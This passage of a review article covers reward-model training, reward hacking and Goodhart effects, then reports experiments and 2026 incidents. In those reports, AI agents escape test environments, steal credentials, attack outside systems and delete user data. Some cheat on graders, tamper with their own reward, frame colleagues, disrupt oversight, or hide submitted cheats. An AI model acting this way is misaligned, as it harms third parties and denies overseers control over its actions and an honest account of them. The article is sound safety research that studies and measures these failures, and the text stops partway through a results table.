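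*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies this result to training on written principles by treating each principle as a voter. An answer can then earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

They explain the cause with an example that needs only one judge. Suppose the judge scores answers at 0.5 × detail + 1 × kindness, and compares three answers:

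| Answer | Detail | Kindness | Judge's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Suppose also that the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, so training assigns weights of about 1.00 to detail and 0.06 to kindness. The learned reward then ranks B above C, although the only judge prefers C. Ordinary training has no such limit, but disagreement between voters can have the same effect, because large weights produce a high loss on every comparison that the voters dispute.

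Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, can fail in the same way. Better data can help, since linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. Even then, the reward can violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to agree with the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this condition is always desirable, because the result would switch completely from one side to the other as support passed 50%.

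These theorems rest on constructed cases and don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, compared two linear rewards on real preference data from a deliberation study. Their method, which penalises contradicting unanimous or majority preferences, produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

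### Whether to represent disagreement or resolve it

Matching the spread of opinion suits questions of taste. If 70% of people like a brisk tone and 30% a chatty one, an assistant can vary its tone in those proportions without harm. But if 30% of people believed that antibiotics cure colds, an assistant that matched opinion would say so in three answers out of ten, and if 10% of raters enjoyed seeing patients mocked for their weight, it would mock one patient in ten.

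Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only where a question has no single correct answer. This condition excludes the claim about antibiotics, but excluding the mockery requires a further moral judgement that some preferences should not count. The training objective makes neither distinction, so developers have to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and people disagree about that too.

Majority rule works best when disagreement is mostly due to error. If 101 raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a medical fact, the majority is right about 98% of the time, while a policy that gave each answer as often as the raters chose it would be right about 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can help for this reason. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which researchers attribute to noise. But if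 the raters shared a misconception and each had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

On moral questions, majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of families slightly prefer blunt answers and 40% find them devastating, the comparisons may record only a 60–40 split. Halpern and colleagues explain that such percentages can't reliably identify the answer that does the most good overall. With one comparison per person, it's impossible even to tell whether people are generally indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about the form of those preferences.

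Slocum and colleagues favour proportional representation for contested social questions, because an assistant that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time could entrench dominant views as more people rely on it. But each user usually sees only one answer. If users are split 70–30 and the assistant gives each side's answer in the same proportions, regardless of who is asking, 58% of users receive advice they agree with (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if it always gave the majority's answer. An answer that explained both positions would represent the minority in every conversation, but training would reinforce it only if raters preferred it.

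Separate models for separate groups could in principle give every user advice they agree with. Xiao and colleagues suggest combining preference matching with several reward models. Developers would first have to identify the groups, and Raheja and Pochhi report that they can't do this from pairwise comparisons alone and need rankings of three or more answers. The more optimistic result about two comparisons per person depends on extra assumptions.

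Agreement is also a poor aim when a group is wrong, since a model built for people who believe that antibiotics cure colds would repeat that error to all of them. Separate models also cannot settle a question that affects someone outside the group. A family that wanted openness and one that wanted silence could each have an assistant that agreed with them, but neither assistant's training would have accounted for what the grandmother wanted.

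## Why does optimising a flawed reward go wrong?

Even if everyone agreed on what they wanted from the health assistant, developers would still have to train it on a measurable proxy. A proxy that is nearly right about every answer will produce a policy that is nearly right. If each proxy score is within δ of the true score, any policy's average proxy score is within δ of its average true score, so the policy that maximises the proxy falls short of the best policy by at most 2δ. But developers can usually check a proxy only on the answers they have already seen, and optimisation moves the policy towards other answers.

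### Hackable pairs of rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. The earlier example has such a pair of rewards, since raters scored good, bland and fatal answers +1, 0 and −1, while the ethical values were +1, 0 and −1,000. Moving from bland answers to answers that are usually good but sometimes fatal raises the average rater score and lowers the average ethical value.

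The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning a policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they must rank all the policies in the set identically. A useful proxy is therefore safe in this strict sense only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does.

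If a policy gives all three answers some of the time, training can shift a small probability a from the bland answer to the good one and another small probability b from the bland answer to the fatal one. The raters' average then changes by a − b and the ethical average by a − 1,000b. If b lies anywhere between a/1,000 and a, the raters' average rises and the ethical average falls. If the fatal answer's ethical value were −1.01 instead of −1,000, b would have to lie in the much narrower range between a/1.01 and a. The range disappears only when the gradients of the two averages point in the same direction.

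*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this picture into a proof for tasks with many steps. Where the gradients of the two returns point in different directions, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. The harder part is showing that if the gradients point the same way throughout an open region, the two returns rank every policy alike. This follows because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so a pattern that holds in one small region extends to the whole space. The problem remains even if we ignore bad policies, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return also contains an open region.

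Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which gives eight policies. The owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If it could clean a room on some days only, the proxy would rank cleaning the attic one day in ten above cleaning the kitchen every day.

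Skalse and colleagues published a proof that every finite set with at least two distinguishable policies has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently from the true reward. In 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Consider three policies that flatter 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and are otherwise frank. Any reward that distinguishes them ranks them in that order or in reverse, so two such rewards either agree completely or disagree completely. The correction excludes only special cases like this one.

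Neither theorem clearly applies to language models. Their probabilities can vary continuously, so their possible policies do not form a finite set. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open region. For infinite sets without an open region, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a safe, non-trivial proxy and another that does not.

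The theorem also proves only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. The definition includes cases in which the true reward is high and the proxy reward low, which training on the proxy is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does not establish how large the loss would be either. When the fatal answer is worth −1.01, no change that raises the raters' average can lower the ethical average by more than 0.005.

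### Why true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, training that keeps raising the proxy reward often raises the true reward at first and later lowers it.

Suppose the health assistant's reference model gives a bland answer 90% of the time, a careful one 9% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. The proxy scores these answers 0, 0.8 and 1, but their true values are 0, 1 and −0.5. The table shows the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, where a lower β means stronger optimisation.

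| β | Bland | Careful | Flattering | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 67% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 55% | 45% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0.97 | −0.29 |

At first, careful and flattering answers both replace bland ones, and the careful answers raise the true reward. Once almost no bland answers remain, the proxy reward can rise further only if flattering answers replace careful ones.

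*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces (a triangle in the assistant's case), and each reward is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90° apart. But when the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and the true reward falls if the sliding direction is more than 90° from the true reward's. This can happen at each new face, so the risk grows with optimisation. The risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

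They tested how common the pattern is in four kinds of small simulated environment, using randomly generated true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this percentage does not predict how often this would happen in a real system, but it shows that the effect is neither rare nor inevitable.

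Two studies from 2022 made the effect widely known. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote flawed rewards by hand for several simulated tasks, and Skalse and colleagues report that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of these experiments, the flawed reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In one task, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the flawed reward measures average speed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. By the true measure, the result was about 25 times worse than when the automated cars imitated human drivers.

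The other study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, dealt with language models. Measuring people's true preferences at every stage of training is too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold standard" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements and then optimised a language model to score well on the proxies. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and it fell more gently when the proxy was larger or had more training data.

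Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the policy's average score under the large model from 16.4 to 9.2. They did not train a policy directly on the large model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

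### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the table of bland, careful and flattering answers, a moderate KL penalty prevents most of the harm. But Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases.

To see why, write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. Let p be the probability that the reference model gives an answer whose error exceeds some large number t. Now consider a policy that picks one of these answers with probability ε and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its proxy reward rises by roughly εt, but its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

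ε log(1/p)

Suppose the errors have a heavy tail with p = 1/t². An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion, and log(1/p) is about 27.6. If the policy shifts to giving such answers with probability ε = 0.001, the proxy reward rises by about 1,000 and the KL divergence by less than 0.03. A larger t and a smaller ε can make the reward increase arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small, so for any β the increase can exceed the KL penalty. Raising ε above 0.001 can improve the objective further. If the policy gave only such answers, the proxy reward would rise by about a million, with a KL penalty of 27.6β. If the size of an error is unrelated to the quality of the answer, the final policy has a very high proxy reward but is no better than the reference model.

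With light tails, by contrast, optimising the proxy can improve the true value. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed across the reference model's answers, with variances v and s. The KL-penalised solution then raises the average true value by v/β and the average error by s/β. The proxy rises by more than the true value, but the true value keeps improving as β falls.

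Real reward models may match neither case. If a model's scores have a maximum, it cannot overrate an answer without limit, but its errors can still be large compared with β. Errors also often depend on the kind of answer. The proxy in the table never overrates an answer by more than 1.5, but because it overrates flattery, strong optimisation still makes the policy worse than the reference model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that distance from the starting policy does not determine how vulnerable a system is, because a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit and a large one can lead to answers that the proxy scores accurately.

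### A railway junction with one wrong value

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how much harm a single mistake could do in the worst case. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. A needless turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The agent's values match people's for three of the four outcomes but are wrong about the crash.

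Their example optimiser works like the KL-penalised solution, with the optimising power k in place of 1/β. The table assumes all four outcomes start out equally likely.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent | Probability at k = 10 | Probability at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 26% | 0.005% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 0% |
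| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 70% | 99.995% |

The average value to people falls from 0.5 before optimisation to 0.26 at k = 10 and almost zero at k = 100.

Their theorem applies to any finite list of outcomes that are not all equally valuable to people and none of which people consider perfect. They call a proxy catastrophic if, whatever the starting probabilities, the average value to people falls to the lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit. Suppose training guarantees only that the agent's values are wrong for at most a given fraction of N outcomes. A catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee if and only if the fraction is at least 1/N, which allows a single error. The proof places that error on the worst outcome, so that the agent values it most. With 20 switches there are over a million outcomes, so an agent could be right about 99.9999% of them and still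 have a catastrophic proxy.

Perfect outcomes make people's values more robust. If people considered ten of a thousand outcomes perfect, and their values were not all-or-nothing, a proxy would need at least eleven errors to be catastrophic, because it would have to undervalue all ten and overvalue the worst outcome. But an agent can value everything that people value and still do harm by trading those things off differently. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, it might sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

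The theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Most single errors would not be catastrophic. For example, if the agent valued a turn by train 2 at 0.8 instead of 0.7, it would still prefer to send both trains straight on. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that estimating how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy would require a probability distribution over the proxies it might produce, which their model does not include.

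Unlimited optimising power is also a strong assumption. Suppose the starting policy crashed the trains only once in a million times and otherwise chose equally among the three safe outcomes. At k = 10 the probability of a crash would be about seven in a million, and a crash would become more likely than sending both trains straight on only once k exceeded 127. In that range, a good starting policy and a limit on optimisation would protect people even though the outcome with the highest reward was a disaster.

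### Ways to limit optimisation

Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training early. Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is within 90° of the true reward's direction, so it cannot lower the true reward. Training can therefore continue while the proxy gain per unit of movement is at least sin θ times the steepest gain possible. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the gain falls below half of the steepest. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their simulations, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires developers to know θ, and if the real angle is larger, the policy may do as badly as it would have without the rule.

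Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of human driving. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero across the situations and actions that this policy encounters, and they count a trained policy as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. They then prove a bound. If g is the improvement in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true reward is at least

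(g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how far the trained policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the true reward improves by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 and r and g stay the same, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement.

The χ² measure penalises behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the trained policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base policy spent 0.1%, that situation adds about 10 to χ² but only about 0.46 to KL.

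The measure also covers the states that a policy reaches, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the policy's actions in each state with those of the base policy. This matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ when an assistant holds a long conversation or uses tools.

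The table shows the true reward in four settings, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
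| Diabetes care | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Each penalty prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and diabetes settings the KL penalty on actions mostly just kept the policy where it started. These are also best-case figures, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which developers would not normally have.

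In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proposed training against a whole set of plausible rewards. They consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like a contest between two learning systems, but the worst reward has an exact formula. It leads to a tighter guarantee, in which the true reward improves by at least

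r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

standard deviations. In the example with χ² = 1.5, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

Across five test environments, the new method did better than that of Laidlaw and colleagues under worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true reward. The earlier method did worse partly because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had received too little training, so the policy still reached situations that the base policy never did. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and journey time. This version shows which features are easiest to exploit, but it loses its advantage when the true reward depends on features outside the list. For both versions, developers have to fix the proxy, the base policy and r in advance. If the true reward correlates less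 strongly with the proxy than they assumed, it lies outside the set and the guarantee does not apply.

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, uses the proxy reward to rank the options a base policy might choose. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. In the railway example, if the base policy causes a crash once in a million times and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 times, even though the crash has the highest proxy reward. A perfect maximiser would cause one every time. The limit does not depend on the size of the proxy's errors, so it holds even when those errors are heavy-tailed.

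Best-of-n sampling, a common method, has the same limit. It draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, so an answer can become at most n times as likely as before. Wahi cites a proof that the method's KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100.

The guarantee weakens when a system makes many choices. If each run carries a crash risk of up to one in 10,000, a railway that ran the quantilizer a million times could expect up to 100 crashes. The risk also multiplies if an agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With ten steps and q at 1%, a particular harmful plan could become 100¹⁰ times as likely, so it is safer to quantilize over whole plans.

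Quantilizers also depend on serious harm being rare under the base policy. This is plausible for train crashes, but less so for harms that people commit routinely. Suppose the base policy imitates doctors who wrongly attribute chest pain to anxiety in 20% of their female patients. With q at 1%, a quantilizer's limit is 100 times that rate, so every woman with chest pain could receive that diagnosis if it scored well on the proxy.

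## What have models learned from flawed rewards in practice?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example of an agent exploiting a flawed reward. The agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, with the game's score as its reward. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

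A policy that can only steer a boat can do little harm elsewhere, but a language model uses the same parameters to write code, give advice and operate computers. Rewarding it for cheating at one task could therefore change how it behaves in others. Since late 2025, several experiments have tested whether this happens.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model had learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments by passing the automatic tests without solving the problems. The model then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the misbehaviour appears in areas where training never rewarded it. Ordinary RLHF corrected the misbehaviour mainly in chat.

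Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to see whether the result held elsewhere. They used open tools and four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.

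The models trained on competition programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. The researchers removed the easy problems and gave a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for setting out the reasoning in the right format. If a model tries a hard problem eight times, cheats once and fails honestly seven times, always in the right format, the cheating answer scores 5 and the others score 1. Under GRPO's formula, which the training method closely follows, the cheating answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure has −0.38. An honest solution would also score 5, but on hard problems the model may never produce one.

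The models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the instructions did not mention the loopholes, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. Golechha, Black and Bloom also trained baseline models with the loopholes closed. They then gave the models six tests of misconduct. An AI judge counted only answers that showed clear ill intent, not confused or garbled ones.

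The table shows the results for the four prompted runs with the worst misconduct, and for every document run that learned to cheat. Only one of these runs had a KL penalty.

| Model and version | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B, prompted, with KL penalty | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
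| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The cheating itself reproduced well. In the prompted version, all four models learned to cheat at most strengths of the KL penalty, although they were instructed not to. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

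The spread to other misconduct reproduced only in part. Most of the prompted models framed colleagues and disrupted oversight more often than the baselines, but GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. In the document version, the increase was clear for Olmo 32B. Olmo 7B had the highest scores, but its baseline had also drifted towards misconduct, so the effect of cheating is less certain. The averages also depend heavily on the test of framing a colleague, which contributes almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the worst run in the table.

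Some of the misconduct may come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. Training on the documents alone raised the misconduct scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise. When a configuration error combined the documents with the prompts, all four models learned to cheat, but GPT-OSS 120B's misconduct fell significantly. Cheating in training can therefore lead to other misconduct but doesn't always, and Golechha and colleagues don't know what determines whether it does.

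The KL penalty gave little protection at the strengths the researchers used, and it may have had a drawback. In the two comparisons they examined closely, the model with the stronger penalty more often wrote reasoning that tried to solve the problem honestly, then submitted a cheat without mentioning it. They did not repeat these runs, so this result is tentative and needs further testing. They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable, but their results were less clear than Anthropic's.

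### An Opus-class model and 80 flawed environments

The replication used small or already finished models and artificial loopholes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment closer to commercial practice. To approximate a real training run in which nobody had worked to prevent reward hacking, it trained a model of its large Opus class extensively with reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable.

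The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training and behaved much worse elsewhere. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice when this would satisfy a grader. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire for a high score.

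The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no way to raise the score through misconduct. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Its misconduct was severe but depended on the prospect of reward, so ordinary tests gave little warning of it.

In September, Anthropic published results from a simulation that compared Hacker-Opus with eight production models. The instructions ruled out exploiting unrelated weaknesses, but the only way to complete the task was to attack an outside website. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the simulation measured willingness more than skill. Hacker-Opus carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%. None of the production models did.

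The most informative comparison is with the checkpoint from which Hacker-Opus started, which made no unauthorised attacks in the simulations. This shows that the added training made the difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cheating, because Hacker-Opus had also received more reinforcement learning. The production models had been through reinforcement learning too, though with different mixtures of tasks, and did not attack, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. Golechha and colleagues tested the effect of cheating more directly, using baselines that closed the loopholes and left the rest of the training nearly unchanged.

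The researchers also chose the 80 environments for their flaws. The experiment shows what heavy exposure to hackable rewards can do to a large model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the few loopholes that developers overlook in an ordinary training run.

### The incidents of 2026

Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the head of Anthropic's frontier red team told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

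Anthropic's September assessment covers four of the company's own incidents, all in exercises where a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's live database.
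- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it on the internet and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident. It tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the command for doing so did not work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

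Anthropic at first described the incidents it had found by July as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

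Anthropic also reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs that the target was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model noted that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

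Reminders about the permitted scope lost much of their effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. In reruns, it took some action against the company's site about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and to zero when the user's instructions prohibited it.

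The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. But when Anthropic gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

### Whether reward hacking caused the incidents

Stealing an answer key is reward hacking, but that term describes the act, not the training that led to it. The experiments show that training on hackable rewards can make a model willing to carry out such attacks. The claim that this training caused the incidents is an inference. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their test environments more than others, but it has not confirmed a root cause.

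The incidents provide some support for the inference. All four models pursued the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no other goals, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. This resembles the behaviour of Hacker-Opus, whose misconduct also served its task.

Anthropic found milder versions of the same reasoning in its training records. It used a classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, justified ignoring it and then broke it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued in effect that the tests would not check for compliance.

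Some training tasks also had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 behaved recklessly or dishonestly, for example by inventing data or bypassing a login, and excused this by saying that the website was simulated, which was true in training. A model that learns to assume that unfamiliar systems are simulated and that anything is allowed in a simulation would be dangerous on the real internet. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, where a rule that fits the training environment produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

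The flagged reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training. If it had consistently earned higher rewards, training should have made it more common. It could still have earned higher rewards in a few kinds of task, and the classifier could only find reasoning that the model wrote down.

Hacker-Opus also misbehaves differently from Mythos 5, in that it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 did severe harm only when it had explained away at least part of the situation as fake, and it never carried out the website attack that Hacker-Opus performed in 38% of runs. Hacker-Opus may therefore be a poor guide to what went wrong in Mythos 5, even if flawed rewards contributed to the misbehaviour of both.

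Another possible cause is missing training. Anthropic had built a few environments that rewarded a model for accepting that it could not finish a task. It dropped them from the training of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. In a later comparison, a version trained with a wider set of such environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Reward hacking may still have contributed, since the missing training might have counteracted it. The comparison cannot show how much the hackable environments mattered, because it did not vary them.

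### What the tests before release missed

Anthropic's alignment tests of Mythos 5 before its release showed a slight decline after the company removed those environments, but the change was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found the new version more usable. None of the tests involved a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic is now also adding tests that run for thousands of turns and involve several agents, which suggests that its earlier tests covered such conditions poorly.

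After the incidents, it built simulations that recreated the missing conditions. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in an exercise that had no permitted solution, and how often it tried to leave its test environment when it could not otherwise complete ordinary technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
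| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out for its harmful actions, so a test of this kind could have given warning. The newer Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape during technical work but took severely harmful actions in a third of the security exercises. A developer who ran only the escape test would have thought the problem was solved.

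These percentages probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in a fixed environment, because the AI system that ran the simulations tried to provoke misconduct. The models were also right when they said their surroundings were fake. Anthropic therefore treats the differences between models as more reliable than the rates, and is cautious even about the exact ranking.

### How often current models cheat

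The newest models appear to cheat less. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. This test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

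Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table combines figures from its own page with others that InternetUA reported.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
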